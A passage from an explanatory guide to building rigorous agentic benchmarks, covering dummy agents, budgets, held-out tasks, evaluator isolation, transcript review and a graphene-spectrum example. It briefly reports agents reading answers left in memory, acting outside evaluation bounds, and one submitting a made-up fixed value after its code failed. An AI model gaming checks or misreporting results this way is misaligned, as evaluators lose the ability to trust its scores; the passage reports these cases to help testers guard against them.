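A dummy agent that does nothing is also worth including, because it can catch tasks that don't require the ability being tested. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. Some tasks asked for changes that the airline's rules did not allow, and the scoring program counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

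Budgets should match in more than one unit, so that extra spending is not mistaken for better reasoning. *Harbor-Index* reports that open models cost far more in Claude Code than in Terminus-2 because the provider, which charges less for text it has already processed, could reuse such text less often. With equal dollar budgets, the models in Claude Code would have had less computation. Equal token budgets would avoid that problem but would not account for differences in price and speed. If the ranking changes with the unit, the tester should report both results.

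Plotting score against budget shows whether a cutoff penalises a slower setup, as the standard time limits did to Terminus-2, and whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. Models can respond very differently to a larger budget. When Ye and colleagues raised the reasoning budget from low to high, the share of general tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on all three attempts rose by 23.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7 points. A comparison at one setting could therefore favour either model.

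Fixing the prompts and hints before the final runs keeps a human idea or a head start from being mistaken for a benefit of the scaffold. A loop and a free agent cannot have identical instructions, because the model in a loop has to return a program, while a free agent has to manage a project. But both can have the same facts about the task, the same hints and the same starting program. Testers should also spend equal effort tuning each setup. To support a claim about open-ended reasoning, they should repeat the test at several levels of Kang and colleagues' ladder of guidance.

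### Protecting the tasks and the scoring

Testing on held-out tasks shows whether a scaffold works only on the tasks its designers used to improve it. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, warn against reading individual test failures and then editing the prompt to fix them. After such edits, those tasks no longer measure how well the agent handles new problems.

With the 100 tasks in the invented example, it would be better to tune on a small set and keep most of the tasks for the final score. NAAIMES suggests three separate sets, with two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. That split would leave only about 25 tasks in the final set. The standard error of the interaction would double to about 19 points, and a 22-point result could easily be luck. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute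 size of a set usually matters more.

The evaluator program needs protection from the agent. *Claw-Eval* keeps grading materials out of the agent's workspace until the run ends, then scores the run from records the agent could not edit. Zhu and colleagues report that KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, left correct answers in memory where agents could read them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also documents agents with wide freedom acting outside an evaluation's bounds, so the design has to include isolation.

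Zhu and colleagues turned such precautions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that a passing score reflects real success. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. They also recommend an automatic solver that completes every task. This is especially useful for claims that a model cannot do something, because it proves the tasks are possible.

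The first condition is hard to meet in research, where an agent might solve a problem by insight, by trying thousands of settings or by remembering a paper. Reading transcripts helps tell these apart and also exposes cheating. In Kirgis's *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (2025), one agent had to reproduce a paper's results and submitted a made-up fixed value after its code failed.

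Models can read some of the transcripts, but testers need to check the models' judgements against human ones. Ye and colleagues found that an ordinary AI judge missed 44% of the safety violations that their full system detected, which combined an AI judge with fixed checks of the agents' actions. Transcripts can also reveal undeserved failures. Anthropic describes a model that failed a task as written because it found a better solution.

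### How missing files changed the meaning of a score

A small example from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face shows why both the evaluator program and the transcripts need checking. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) rebuilt a public task about graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a Raman spectrum, which shows how the material scatters laser light. The ratio of two peaks indicates how many defects the material has.

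PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide to building agent evaluations, describes a script that read peak heights directly, without fitting curves. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so an evaluator that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide's evaluator also checks the fitted values for each peak. Without these checks, a perfect score would not be evidence that an agent could fit a spectrum.

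The evaluation ran each model three times on the eight tasks. One model, gpt-oss-120b, failed 13 of its 24 attempts, but only two of the failures were bad fits. In the other 11, there was no results file at all. The same runs can therefore produce two very different success rates:

11 ÷ 24 = 46% of all attempts

11 ÷ 13 = 85% of attempts that produced a file

The lower figure is the right one for a user who needs a finished result, but it doesn't show that the model is bad at fitting spectra. The higher figure may be too high, because the model may have been more likely to finish the easier tasks. Only the transcripts can show whether it tried to fit the missing spectra and failed, ran out of time or saved the file in the wrong place. The test used eight artificial spectra from a development set, so neither figure is a good estimate of the model's ability in a real laboratory.

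### Wording the result

OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to get the best performance, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. The budget should include tokens, attempts, time and cost. Evaluators should also explain how any confirmed cheating affected the score.

The tester in the invented example could then write: "As free agents on these 100 tasks, model B's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than model A's (95% interval 7 to 33). In the fixed loop, we could not tell which model was better. B's score relative to A's was 22 points higher with the agent scaffold than in the loop (3 to 41)." If the tester also names the budget and scaffolds, this supports a comparison under equal conditions. B's 70 successes also show what that system can do, if the transcripts confirm that they are genuine. A's 50 failures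 as a free agent do not show that A cannot do those tasks, especially since it solved 60 in the loop.

B might have gained 12 points by choosing better strategies or, like the free agents in AutoExperiment, by debugging, so the scores alone do not show that B is better at open-ended reasoning. To find out, the tester could add a third scaffold, a fixed loop with a repair step. If B scored 68 there, repair could account for 10 of the 12 points, leaving little to credit to strategy.

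Another useful comparison is with a search that only adjusts numerical settings. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) includes one in its tests of research agents. If an agent cannot beat that search with the same budget, the agent's score is not evidence that it discovered a better method.
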